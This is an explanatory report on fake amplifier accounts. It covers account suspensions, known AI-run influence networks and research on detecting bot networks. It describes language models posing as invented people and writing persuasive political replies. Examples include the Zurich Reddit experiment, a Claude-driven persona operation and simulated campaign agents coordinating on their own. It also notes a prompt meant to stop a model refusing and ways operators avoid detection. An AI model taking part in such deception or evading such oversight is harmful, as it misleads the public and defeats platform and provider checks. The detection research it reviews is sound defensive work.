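On 27 July 2021 Twitter suspended eight accounts that promoted audits of the 2020 election result in Arizona and other states. A 2023 study in the sociology journal *Socius* examined 245,020 tweets containing the words "Arizona audit", posted from ten days before the suspension to nine days after it. The researchers found no evidence that the suspension improved the quality of the information people shared.

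Among the ten accounts that posted most each day, audit supporters sent 65.8 percent of the tweets before the suspension and 75.9 percent afterwards. The daily counts of top-ten accounts that spread conspiracy theories added up to 34 both before and after the suspension.

Two of these accounts show that posting the most does not always bring the most reposts. One had 366 followers and posted 859 tweets in the nine days after the suspension, about 95 a day. It was the busiest account in the sample on six of those days but was never among the most reposted. The other had 2,710 followers and was the busiest on 12 of the 20 days, but was among the most reposted on three days.

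The study could not have detected the most direct benefit of the suspension, which is that people no longer see the eight accounts' posts. Twitter's terms required the researchers to leave out everything those accounts had posted, including tweets from before 27 July. The "before" period was therefore already missing those posts, so the comparison can show only whether other people behaved differently.

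There was little reason to expect the suspension to reduce what people saw. In a separate collection of about 200,000 tweets from before the suspension, only one post from the suspended group's main account had more than 200 reposts. The suspension also gave supporters something new to post about. Four of the 21 most reposted tweets from the day of the suspension on announced it, and the most popular pro-audit tweet urged people not to let it distract them.

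Differences between the two cases could explain their different results. In January 2021 Twitter removed accounts that had supplied about a quarter of the panel's misinformation, just after their cause had failed. In July Twitter removed eight accounts that few people reposted. The audit was still under way then, and state politicians and much larger accounts were promoting it.

### Removing nine accounts, or thirty

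A simulation addresses the question more directly, because it removes only accounts that repost. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, analysed 4.5 million tweets from the first months of the war that began in October 2023. They found 541 accounts in 11 coordinated groups, then examined the 191 posts that at least five members of the same group had reposted. A language model, GPT-5.2, classed 12 of these posts as misleading, and one of the researchers compared those 12 with fact-checks.

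The coordinated accounts had reposted the 12 misleading posts 237 times. Of the 178 accounts responsible, eight reposted five of the posts each, one reposted four, two reposted three, twenty reposted two, and the other 147 reposted one.

In the informed version of the simulation, Elmas and colleagues ranked the accounts by these misleading reposts and removed them starting with the highest-ranked. They report results for removing nine and thirty accounts, and the other rows are derived from the same counts.

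| Accounts removed | Misleading reposts removed | Share of the 237 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 × 8 = 40 | 16.9% |
| 9 | 40 + 4 = 44 | 18.6% |
| 11 | 44 + 2 × 3 = 50 | 21.1% |
| 30 | 50 + 19 × 2 = 88 | 37.1% |
| 60 | 88 + 2 + 29 × 1 = 119 | 50.2% |
| 178 | 237 | 100% |

Suspending nine accounts picked at random from the 178 would remove about 5 percent of the misleading reposts on average, so choosing accounts by the ranking is more than three times as effective. But the benefit per account shrinks quickly, and after the first 31 accounts, each further suspension removes only one repost.

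Removing nine accounts also took away all coordinated support from five of the 12 misleading posts, and removing 30 did not increase that number. The first eight accounts appear to be one small group whose members all reposted the same five posts, which falsely claimed that Al Jazeera had staged footage of dead bodies in Gaza. So much of the early gain comes from finding that one group.

In the uninformed version, the platform doesn't know which posts are misleading. Elmas and colleagues ranked all 532 accounts that had reposted any of the 191 posts by their total reposts of those posts, and again removed the busiest first. This removed far fewer misleading reposts at every step up to thirty accounts, and left every misleading post with at least one coordinated reposter. Most of the busiest accounts were promoting advocacy, which is different from spreading false claims. The uninformed version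 is probably more realistic in the first days of a war, which weakens the case for suspending whoever reposts most.

Even the informed ranking overstates what a platform could achieve, because it uses hindsight: it ranks accounts by the same reposts that it then counts as removed. A platform has to choose accounts by their past activity, without knowing which ones will spread the next false claims. A fairer simulation would rank accounts on October's posts and count the reposts they made in November.

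It also assumes that nobody replaces the removed accounts. An operator who can replace nine amplifiers in a day loses little from their removal, but accounts with an established following take much longer to replace, as the replacement model showed.

The percentages also cover only reposts by coordinated accounts. The most reposted false claim in one Indonesian-language group was that Shani Louk, a woman abducted during the Hamas attack, had turned up alive in a Gaza hospital. Group members made 44 of the claim's 691 reposts in the dataset, so suspending the entire group would have directly removed 6.4 percent of them. The effect would be larger if some of the other 647 reposts came from people who had seen the post because of the group, but the data can't show how many did.

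### Moving to other platforms

People who lose their accounts may continue elsewhere. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) studied Gettr, a Twitter-like site popular with the American far right, and compared 454 verified users whom Twitter had suspended with 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53 percent of the suspended users were active on Gettr. Among the others, 10 percent were active on Gettr and 69 percent on Twitter. The suspended users also stayed on Gettr for longer.

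Most of their audience did not follow them to Gettr in the same way. Only about 4 percent of Gettr's unverified users were active on a typical day. Mekacher and colleagues found that suspending prominent users could send a wave of new users to Gettr without as many people leaving Twitter. However, the suspended users were well-known people with verified accounts, so they were closer to originators than to amplifiers.

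Committed members are also the most likely to stay when companies try to shut down a whole site. In 2022 several technology firms stopped serving Kiwi Farms, a forum that organised harassment campaigns. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) found that the forum's posts, active users and traffic all fell by about half. Roughly 87 percent of casual users left, but half of the core members stayed, and some activity moved to Telegram. Something similar may happen when a platform removes a movement's leaders. *Subdued but Unbroken* studied about nine thousand Twitter supporters of the Proud Boys, a far-right American group, and found that they remained largely connected to one another after Twitter banned the group.

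If X suspended a sincere hyper-active amplifier such as the tram resident, she might move to Gettr or Telegram, but she would probably reach fewer of the neighbours she wants to persuade. Hired and fake amplifiers post wherever their operator chooses, and the operator has little reason to leave X if the audience is still there and a new account costs about a cent.

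## What have AI-run networks looked like so far?

In most known AI-run networks, language models wrote the posts while people or simple scripts decided what each account did. Few of these networks got much engagement from real users. But researchers know about them largely because the operators were careless or relied on an AI company that could read their requests. Better-hidden networks may be quite different.

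### Four levels of autonomy

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, sort influence operations into levels by how much the operator leaves to AI models. Their paper is about Africa, but the levels apply anywhere.

| Level | What the models do | In the tram example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content production | Write, translate or vary messages for people to use | An employee asks a chatbot for forty versions of one complaint and posts them by hand |
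| 2. Coordinated synthetic personas | Help many accounts keep distinct identities and push the same line, while people largely direct them | Each amplifier has its own biography and style, but the consultancy sets the topics |
| 3. Adaptive multi-agent campaigns | Respond to engagement, change messages or targets, and coordinate accounts with less supervision | Complaints about noise get more replies than complaints about cost, so the software moves thirty accounts to noise |
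| 4. Goal-revising swarms | Also change intermediate objectives and reassign tasks | The software gives up on the council and starts working on the next election |

Schroeder and colleagues call level four speculative and see no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms run influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, in which people provide judgement and local knowledge and models produce text in bulk. A network does not reach a higher level just by posting a lot of AI-written text, so forty accounts that repost centrally written messages on a fixed schedule are not a swarm, even if a model wrote every message.

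An account that only reposts does not need a language model. Models are more useful to amplifiers that reply, and several of the known networks consisted mainly or entirely of accounts that replied to strangers.

### fox8 and the Russian bot farm

In 2023, ChatGPT often refused forbidden requests with a stock sentence containing the words "as an AI language model". Some bot operators posted these refusals without noticing. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it since October 2022. They checked 100 of these accounts by hand. About 76 seemed to belong to people quoting or sharing ChatGPT's output, and the other 24 looked like bots.

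Yang and Menczer found 1,140 bot-like accounts that kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, and named the network fox8 after one of the sites. All 1,140 had also posted the telltale refusal phrase, so the count leaves out any account in the network that never posted it. The search probably turned up other networks too. If 24 percent of the 9,112 accounts were bots, there were about 2,200 bots, roughly 1,000 more than fox8 contained. The 24 percent estimate comes from a sample of only 100 accounts, so the number of bots outside fox8 could be anywhere from about 400 to 1,900.

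ChatGPT appears to have written fox8's original posts and replies, but not to have chosen whether an account would post, reply, repost or quote. On average, 26 percent of an account's tweets were original, 36 percent were replies and 38 percent were reposts or quotes. These proportions were so similar across accounts that Yang and Menczer suspect the same preset probabilities governed every account's actions.

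Most of the accounts were more than seven years old. They had 74 followers on average, posted stolen selfies and mainly promoted cryptocurrency. This puts fox8 at level two. The accounts reposted and replied to one another to inflate their engagement, but Yang and Menczer give no figure for reactions from real people. X removed all 1,140 accounts after the study appeared, according to *Scientists found over 1,000 AI bots on X stealing selfies* (2023). Nobody has shown whether the operator came back.

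There is much stronger evidence about who ran another early network, which was also level two. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024), the Russian state broadcaster RT developed a bot farm that Russia's Federal Security Service operated. The operators used AI to help create profiles, many of invented Americans, and used the profiles to promote messages that suited the Russian government.

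US investigators searched 968 X accounts and seized two internet domains, and X then suspended the accounts that were still up. The Justice Department did not say how many accounts X had already suspended, or how many real people had responded to the posts. American, Canadian and Dutch agencies also published a technical description of the software behind the accounts, so that platforms could recognise it if the operators used it again.

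### Networks that reply to strangers

An account with no followers can still reach readers by replying to someone who has them. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes at least 686 accounts on X that used this method before the 2024 US election. The accounts posed as conservatives and posted more than 130,000 times, always in reply to real users. They supported Donald Trump, attacked Democratic Senate candidates and took sides in two Republican primaries. They also replied to posts about sport, probably to look like ordinary people.

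The accounts had an average of 24 followers, and most of those followers were apparently fake. A typical reply was seen a few dozen times. If replies averaged 30 views each, the network collected about four million views. The replies received only 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or one repost for every 53 replies and one like for every 42.

Some posts revealed which models the network used. In May 2024, one account told a senator it was a language model trained by OpenAI. In June, the operator switched to Dolphin, a model tuned to refuse less. Dolphin sometimes ended posts with notes about its instructions. Some of these notes mentioned kittens and a $2,000 tip, which match a prompt published by Dolphin's creator. That prompt promises the model money for obeying and says that a kitten will die if it refuses.

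The model adapted each reply to the post above it, but people seem to have chosen the candidates and designed many of the profiles. The accounts never answered anyone who replied to them. This network is at level two. Linvill and Warren could not identify the operator, but they doubted it was a lone enthusiast or a foreign state and thought it might be a domestic campaign.

X seems to have taken no action against the network for months. Linvill and Warren searched archived data for accounts in the network that X had already suspended and found none, although the first post dated from January 2024 and they were writing at the end of September. Many of the accounts were removed only after NBC News asked about them, according to News Minimalist's *AI bot network promotes Republican candidates and policies on X, study finds*. X had been similarly slow to act on the Chinese accounts that Meta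 named in 2023.

Similar networks kept appearing. DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) quotes a researcher on another pro-Trump network, who thought one person could easily have run it and that it was not getting much authentic engagement. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (August 2025) described at least 400 X accounts that promoted the second Trump administration's positions. Earlier networks often pasted the same message repeatedly, but these accounts used a language model to reword theirs slightly each time. Alethea later cited a count of more than 1,300 accounts and evidence that people were supervising them.

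The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, gives more figures for what appears to be the same network. About 80 percent of the accounts were created in September or October 2024, and a quarter of the posts came at more than 200 words a minute. The outlet reports 123,000 replies and 4.7 million views. If the network wrote these replies, they averaged about 38 views each, much like those in the Clemson study. But nearly half of the posts received likes or comments, while at most 2.4 percent of those in the Clemson study received a like. The later network may have been better at attracting real people, or its accounts may have liked one another's posts.

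Most operators of reply bots probably want money. In Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, X's Nikita Bier says the company removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. Most posted generic commentary about AI to build an audience, in the hope that technology companies would pay for promotion. Bier does not say how many operators ran the accounts.

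He also described a spammer who had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. Bier said X usually responded within 12 to 18 hours. It is unclear whether this spammer used a language model. At least one person said the campaign had flagged their account by mistake, and X restored it about 12 hours after they asked for a review.

### A model that decides when to like and share

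In April 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported on a commercial operator that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for several political clients. The operator gave Claude a description of each persona and used the model to decide whether that persona should comment on a real user's post, like it, share it or ignore it. Claude also wrote the comments.

If the tram consultancy worked this way, it would not need to tell its accounts how to react when a councillor posts a photo of the new tram. The model might have the retired engineer ask what the tram cost and a young mother like someone else's complaint, while the other accounts did nothing. Because each account could ignore most posts, it would not have to be hyper-active.

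This case comes closest to level three, because Claude chose actions for many accounts in response to what other people posted. Level three also requires the model to change the campaign's messages or targets based on what worked, and it is unclear whether Claude did this. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic thought the operator cared more about keeping up a moderate, believable presence over a long period than about going viral.

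Anthropic banned the operator from Claude but could not remove the accounts from X or Facebook. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) linked the operation to a group that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 under the name "A2Z". Losing access to one company's model had therefore not stopped the group. It may have switched to Claude after OpenAI's ban or used both companies' models from the start.

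### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich got a much stronger response from real people. Without telling anyone, they used their accounts to post more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview from November 2024 to March 2025. Users of this Reddit forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For each post, language models drafted several replies and the software picked the one it rated most persuasive. In one version of the experiment, a model first guessed the author's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

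Some comments used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and the AI-written comments earned more than 100. The researchers estimated that they were three to six times as likely to earn one as ordinary users' comments. But these readers, unlike people who come across a political reply on X, had asked strangers to change their minds.

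Reddit's filters had reportedly *shadowbanned* 21 of the 34 accounts, or 62 percent, before the experiment became public. Shadowbanning hides an account's comments from everyone else without telling its owner. The forum's moderators listed the other 13 accounts when they revealed the experiment in April 2025, and Reddit banned all the accounts involved. The filters may have reacted to new accounts or shared connections, as they would with any other spammer, rather than recognised AI-written text.

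The experiment falls between levels one and two. The accounts used false identities, but each identity was made up to suit a particular reply, and the accounts did not work together. The models chose the arguments, but people controlled everything else, and the researchers said they had read every comment before it was posted.

### ChatGPT as one tool among several

OpenAI has reported many operations in which its models did only part of the work. The June edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases, including comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes four covert influence operations. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different models for different tasks.

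*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two Chinese operations that show how such operators think about keeping their networks running. The first was probably the work of a social media team at a private company with provincial governments as clients. The team posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. They also asked it for code to log in to accounts and manage their interactions on several platforms.

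The same people had ChatGPT edit their work reports, which explained how to keep accounts running on Facebook. They planned to give each persona a believable daily life, keep backup accounts and separate the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. This operation reached level two, with invented personas under human direction. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own posts.

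The other group used ChatGPT to make comments and cartoons against American tariffs. One member called the group's accounts a "water army". Accounts that seemed to belong to the same network reposted some of this material and falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. None of these amplifiers appears to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the network may have used AI for its originators and something simpler for its amplifiers.

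X caught some of these accounts. Every account that had quoted one particular post looked inauthentic, and X had apparently suspended all of them without OpenAI's help. The accounts were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI placed the tariff campaign in Category One, the lowest of six on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. This category means that the campaign stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond its own accounts.

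Cases from the second half of 2026 reached more people, but fake amplifiers don't seem to be the reason. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a supposed expert body called the International Burke Institute. Russian operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute on five platforms and replies to real users on Substack. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copied from other people's work. Most posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of category three. ChatGPT also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and summarised their activity for the operators. OpenAI does not report that ChatGPT controlled any accounts, so this case is level one.

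OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, described two more operations. OpenAI rated a Russian campaign in Latin America five out of six and an Iranian operation four. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that these were the first operations OpenAI considered high-impact.

The Russian operators ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center. Its local employees wrote much of its material themselves and apparently did not know who they worked for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators also released fake audio clips. In one, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

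The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Many of the articles drew few comments or reactions. i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) describes how the operation also produced social media comments that presented Iran as a victim resisting American pressure. OpenAI thought a company might have run the operation for a client.

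OpenAI compared the campaigns mentioned in the operators' internal reports. The Russian accounts had used ChatGPT mostly to write those reports for their superiors. Campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Both operations were mainly at level one, so the highest ratings went to operations that left most of the work to people.

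### The selection problem

The known cases are only those that somebody noticed, and in most of them the operator could have avoided the clue that revealed the use of AI.

| Case | What revealed the use of AI | How the operator could have avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| fox8 | Refusals posted by accident | Filter posts for stock phrases |
| Clemson network | Leaked instructions | Filter posts for notes and signatures |
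| Operator that used Claude | Requests that Anthropic could read | Run a model on its own computers |
| Chinese, Russian and Iranian operations of 2026 | Requests that OpenAI could read | Run a model on its own computers |
| Zurich experiment | The researchers told the moderators | Say nothing |
| Russian bot farm | A government investigation | Unclear |

Yang and Menczer wrote that fox8 was probably "the tip of the iceberg" because other operators may be less careless. Suppose there are 100 AI-run networks, 50 careless and 50 careful, and investigators find 30 of the careless ones but only two of the careful ones. Then 94 percent of the known networks are careless, and anyone who judged all AI-run networks by the known ones would overestimate how careless they are.

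A model company's reports also miss operators who don't use its models. OpenAI found that one Chinese influence operator's strategy favoured Chinese models that the operator could run locally, where no company would see the requests. OpenAI also sees what people ask for more clearly than how they use the results. It can count the ChatGPT accounts it bans, but it may find only some of the social media accounts that post the output.

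Known networks could have either lower or higher engagement than hidden ones. Skilful operators may attract more real readers and also hide better, in which case the known networks are less successful than the rest. But widely read networks also draw more scrutiny than unread ones. The Russian campaign in Latin America, for example, provoked fact-checks and official denials. The low engagement in most known cases is therefore weak evidence about the networks that remain hidden.

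These cases also can't show what share of AI-run accounts platforms remove, because nobody knows how many accounts the platforms missed. The Zurich experiment is an exception because the researchers knew every account they had created. Reddit's filters stopped most of them, but 34 accounts on one forum are too few to estimate a general rate, and the researchers were not professional operators trying to keep a network running.

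## Can AI-run accounts be found when each one looks human?

AI-run accounts can sometimes be found even when each one looks human. In tests where researchers know which accounts are fake, detectors can find those that often promote the same thing, even if each account words its posts differently, but they do much worse when the accounts promote it only occasionally. Software that judges accounts one at a time mostly recognises networks like those it has already seen. Most of these tests use simulated accounts, because nobody has a complete list of the AI-run accounts on a live platform.

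### Judging one account at a time

In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) mixed the records of 1,907 real Reddit users with 1,000 simulated accounts that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The simulated accounts posted and commented in a copy of six news forums, where they spread false stories about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and American politics. The researchers tested 11 existing detection methods on this dataset, BotSim-24, and on older Twitter datasets. The table compares the accuracy of six of these methods on BotSim-24 and on TwiBot-20, a collection of Twitter accounts from before ChatGPT.

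| What the method examines | Method | TwiBot-20 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account statistics | AdaBoost | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| Text | Wei and Nguyen's network | 71.3% | 50.8% |
| Text and account statistics | RoBERTa | 85.1% | 67.6% |
| Interactions, text and statistics | GAT | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| Interactions, text and statistics | RGT | 86.9% | 82.3% |
| Interactions, text and statistics | BotRGCN | 86.8% | 89.9% |

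Labeling every account in BotSim-24 as human would be 65.6 percent accurate. The text-only method did worse than that, and RoBERTa did only slightly better. Qiao and colleagues had retrained every method on part of each dataset, including hundreds of the new bots, but the methods still could not reliably distinguish those bots from people by their text. Some of the drop may be due to the switch from Twitter to Reddit, where profiles contain different information.

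Detectors have fallen behind bots before. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) notes that on a 2017 dataset of bots built to look human, the classifiers of that time were much less accurate.

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. Its detector combines an account's profile, the sequence of its posts, reposts and replies, and scores from two programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. The detector measures how regular an account's behaviour is by turning the account's actions into a string of letters and compressing it, because a repetitive string shrinks more than an irregular one.

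TRACE-Bot correctly classified 97.50 percent of the test accounts from BotSim-24 and 98.46 percent of those from a dataset built around fox8, the cryptocurrency botnet that used ChatGPT. In the fox8 test, it misclassified seven of 456 accounts. It missed three bots and mistook four people for bots.

However, Wang and colleagues trained the detector on other accounts from the same two botnets. They also tested each kind of data separately.

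| Data used | fox8 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Behaviour only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Posts only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Using only the profiles worked as well as the full detector or better, which suggests that the detector may have learnt quirks of the datasets. The fox8 bots all belonged to one network from 2022 and 2023, while the real users came from four older collections. A detector could partly separate bots from real users by when their accounts were created or what was fashionable to put in a biography at the time.

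Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Wang and colleagues tested three versions of BotRGCN on BotSim-24 and got between 57 and 69 percent, whereas Qiao and colleagues had reached 89.9 percent with the same method.

TRACE-Bot's results are therefore good evidence that a platform could find more accounts from a network it already knows, perhaps including replacement accounts built from the same template. They provide little evidence about whether it could find a new operator's accounts. Even at the fox8 error rates, if one account in 1,000 on a live platform were a bot, the detector would flag about 18 real people for every bot it caught.

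### What people notice

Users can report accounts that seem fake. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed how well this worked in a five-day experiment on DartPost, a social network built for research. Of the 225 people recruited, 86 took an active part. They shared the site with 80 bots that promoted four positions, including a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food.

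The bots learned which actions to take from rewards and penalties, a method called *reinforcement learning*. They earned rewards for winning followers and changing the tone of other users' posts, and received penalties when the site's automatic detector suspended them. The experiment therefore tests adaptive behaviour more than it tests a language model's fluent writing.

At the end of each day, participants listed the accounts they suspected of being bots. Nobody told them whether they were right, and they did not improve over the five days. Thirty-eight of the 80 bots received no reports. Of the accounts with exactly one report, 47 percent were bots, compared with 63 percent of those with two. Six of the seven accounts with four reports were bots.

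La Gatta and colleagues then pooled the reports, giving more weight to those from people who had been more accurate. The pooled reports had a precision of 0.672 (the share of flagged accounts that were bots) and a recall of 0.513 (the share of bots that were flagged). These rates correspond to flagging 41 bots and 20 real people.

These figures probably overstate how well the participants' reports identify bots. The weights came from checking people's reports against the right answers, which a platform could only approximate through audits. The scores are also consistent with a test group of only the 80 bots and the 86 active participants, although the paper says it assessed people on all 305 accounts. If the smaller group was used, almost half the accounts in it were bots, and the same reports would be much less precise on a site where bots are rare.

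Software trained on older bot collections was 39 to 56 percent accurate, no better than the participants overall. Retraining it on accounts from the experiment raised its accuracy to between 61 and 72 percent. TRACE-Bot also did much better once it was trained on examples from the campaigns it was tested on.

Adding human reports to the best-performing mix of AI detectors raised precision from 0.831 to 0.871 but left recall at 0.675. The reports reduced false accusations but did not help find more bots. The paper lists a higher combined score, an F1 of 0.801, for another mix, but the precision and recall listed for that mix give an F1 of about 0.74.

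### Who follows and answers whom

The methods that held up best on BotSim-24 looked at interactions between accounts, but part of their success is an artefact of how the dataset was built. Qiao and colleagues recorded the real users' comments before creating the bots, so no human in the dataset replies to a bot. A detector can learn this pattern without learning anything about how real botnets behave. When the researchers reversed some of the links to imitate people replying to bots, accuracy fell at first.

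Real users ignore many AI-run accounts, as the Clemson researchers found with the pro-Trump network that replied to strangers, but many ordinary users get no replies either.

Follow relationships can look unnatural too. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined three earlier simulations, including BotSim, in which each bot behaved plausibly on its own. In each simulation, a chain of follows connected fewer than 2 percent of account pairs. On Facebook, about 92 percent of pairs are within five steps of each other. Bu and colleagues also showed that operators can reduce this weakness.

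The contrast is probably smaller in practice. Bu and colleagues compared small, closed simulations with the whole of Facebook, but on a live platform two bots that never follow each other may still be connected through people they both follow. The fox8 accounts did follow one another, so much that they formed a dense cluster. Yang and Menczer found that AI-text detectors could not distinguish these accounts from human ones, but that the accounts' coordination patterns could reveal them.

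### Why a shared goal can still show

Suppose the tram consultancy uses a language model to give each of its forty amplifiers a distinct voice, such as that of a sarcastic student or a worried grandmother. The accounts still have to promote the shopkeeper and the engineer to be of any use to the consultancy.

A repost also has no wording to vary. If the student and the grandmother both repost the engineer's cost estimate, that is a co-action, however different their personalities are. Their replies may share no phrases, but they have to make the same few claims, and software can compare meanings as well as words. The consultancy can promote the claims less often, but then fewer people will see them.

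Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested whether a shared goal alone makes AI-run accounts act alike. They simulated a social network of 50 accounts, each controlled by a language model. Ten were campaign agents that had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users, with 20 accounts sympathetic to the campaign and 20 opposed.

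The researchers ran the campaign agents under three conditions, three times each. In the first, they told each agent the goal but not which other agents shared it. In the second, they also told each agent which others were its teammates. In the third, the agents regularly discussed results in private, and a separate agent combined their suggestions into a common strategy. No human told the agents how to coordinate.

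| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of posts' meaning | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that went to one another | 82% | 96% | 94% | n/a |

The repost measure is the same weighted cosine similarity as in the tram example. Campaign agents that knew only their goal already showed most of the difference from ordinary agents. Learning who their teammates were made them repost one another even more. One agent explained that it wanted to repost a message because several teammates had already engaged with it. The joint strategy increased the difference only a little further.

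The traces were measurable, but Orlando and colleagues did not report how many of the ten agents a detector would have caught or how many ordinary agents it would have flagged. They also caused some of the similarity themselves by giving all ten agents the same candidate and a hashtag nobody else knew at the start. Real operators also give their accounts common instructions, so the setup is realistic, but it makes the high similarity less surprising.

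### Campaigns planted among real Telegram channels

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) ran detectors in *TeleTwin*. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They then added invented campaigns to the data, each with five, ten or twenty channels whose posts came from a language model. The campaigns promoted fictional claims and were never posted to Telegram. The researchers had created the campaigns themselves, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to each one.

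Of the five detectors, one checked for identical text, one for shared links and one for simultaneous posting. Each was almost perfect on campaigns that left that trace, but close to chance on the others. A fourth, which compared words and short phrases, did better but was less accurate when the claims were vague or there was a lot of news.

The fifth detector compared the meanings of posts, using a model that turns each post into a list of numbers. Posts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if one is in English and the other in Russian. For every pair of channels, the detector counted closely matching posts that appeared within six hours of each other and adjusted the count for how much the channels posted. A channel's score was the sum of its five highest adjusted counts.

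| Campaign | AUC | Campaign channels among the top suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Four campaign posts per channel per day | 1.00 | At least 87% |
| One post per day, reworded for each channel | 0.94 | 10% |
| One post per day, in each channel's own style | 0.87 | 3% |

For both the busy and the quiet campaigns, the list of top suspects had as many places as there were campaign channels. For the quiet campaigns, that number was ten.

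Even with an AUC of 0.94, about 6 percent of the 195 real channels outrank a typical campaign channel. That is about 12 channels, enough to fill the top ten. An analyst who reviewed the top ten would find one campaign channel on average, and usually none in the hardest case.

Lowering the detector's threshold finds more of a quiet campaign, but it also flags many real channels. To catch eight of the ten channels in the hardest case, the detector also flagged 16.6 percent of the real channels, or up to 32. When it caught the same share of channels in the busy campaigns, it flagged at most 0.3 percent of the real ones.

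The quiet campaigns published only a quarter as many campaign posts per channel. This supports the idea that heavy promotion makes a network easier to find. An operator can therefore avoid this kind of detection by promoting less on each channel, if it accepts less promotion overall or can run more channels.

### Genuine supporters promote the same things too

As with the angry resident, similarity can show that accounts want the same thing, but not that one operator controls them.

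In the hardest case of the Telegram test, the detector wrongly flagged 30 percent of "alternative-geopolitics" channels, 29 percent of channels that compile open-source intelligence and 27 percent of Iran-aligned channels. It wrongly flagged only 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis say the false alarms came mainly from channels that relay the same sources or repeat one another. A platform that used this threshold would punish some political communities far more than others for posting similar content.

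In the experiment by Orlando and colleagues, the comparison with ordinary agents may also be too easy. The ordinary agents' repost similarity of 0.11 appears to average over supporters and opponents of the candidate. Forty agents form 780 pairs, of which 380 are on the same side and 400 on opposite sides. If opponents never reposted the same things, the average for agents on the same side would be:

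0.11 × 780 / 380 = 0.23

This is a little below the 0.28 for campaign agents given only their goal. The real figure for supporters may be lower, but it would have been fairer to compare the campaign agents with only the 20 sympathetic agents.

When a campaign succeeds in spreading its claims, a detector is more likely to flag ordinary channels by mistake. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated version of the Telegram network, in which some ordinary channels could see the campaign's posts. Between 10 and 15 of these channels began to repeat its claims in their own words, and the detector then wrongly flagged many of them as part of the campaign.

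The objection is strong against suspending accounts for similarity alone, but weaker against using similarity to choose which accounts to investigate, especially when the overlap is as large as in the busy campaigns. Changes over time might also help, though none of these experiments tested that. If all forty tram amplifiers start praising a property developer on the day the consultancy signs him as a client, shared convictions are a poor explanation.

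### How far the simulations can be trusted

The campaign agents clearly stood out in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, but hardly at all in the simulated Telegram network. There, the detector that had found every busy campaign among real channels reached an AUC of only about 0.6, mainly because the simulated ordinary channels were also very similar to one another. They all ran on the same model and reacted to the same news, so by the detector's measure they resembled one another about 40 times as much as real channels did. The simulated campaign channels also published more unrelated posts, which weakened the signal.

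A simulation can therefore make detection look harder than it is if its ordinary users are too alike, or easier than it is if no human ever replies to a bot. The test among real Telegram messages is the most informative one here because it avoids the problem of ordinary users being too alike. But its campaign channels had only two weeks of history, and no real reader or channel could respond to them. Real operators may spend months building an audience, mix AI with human staff and change their methods after a suspension.

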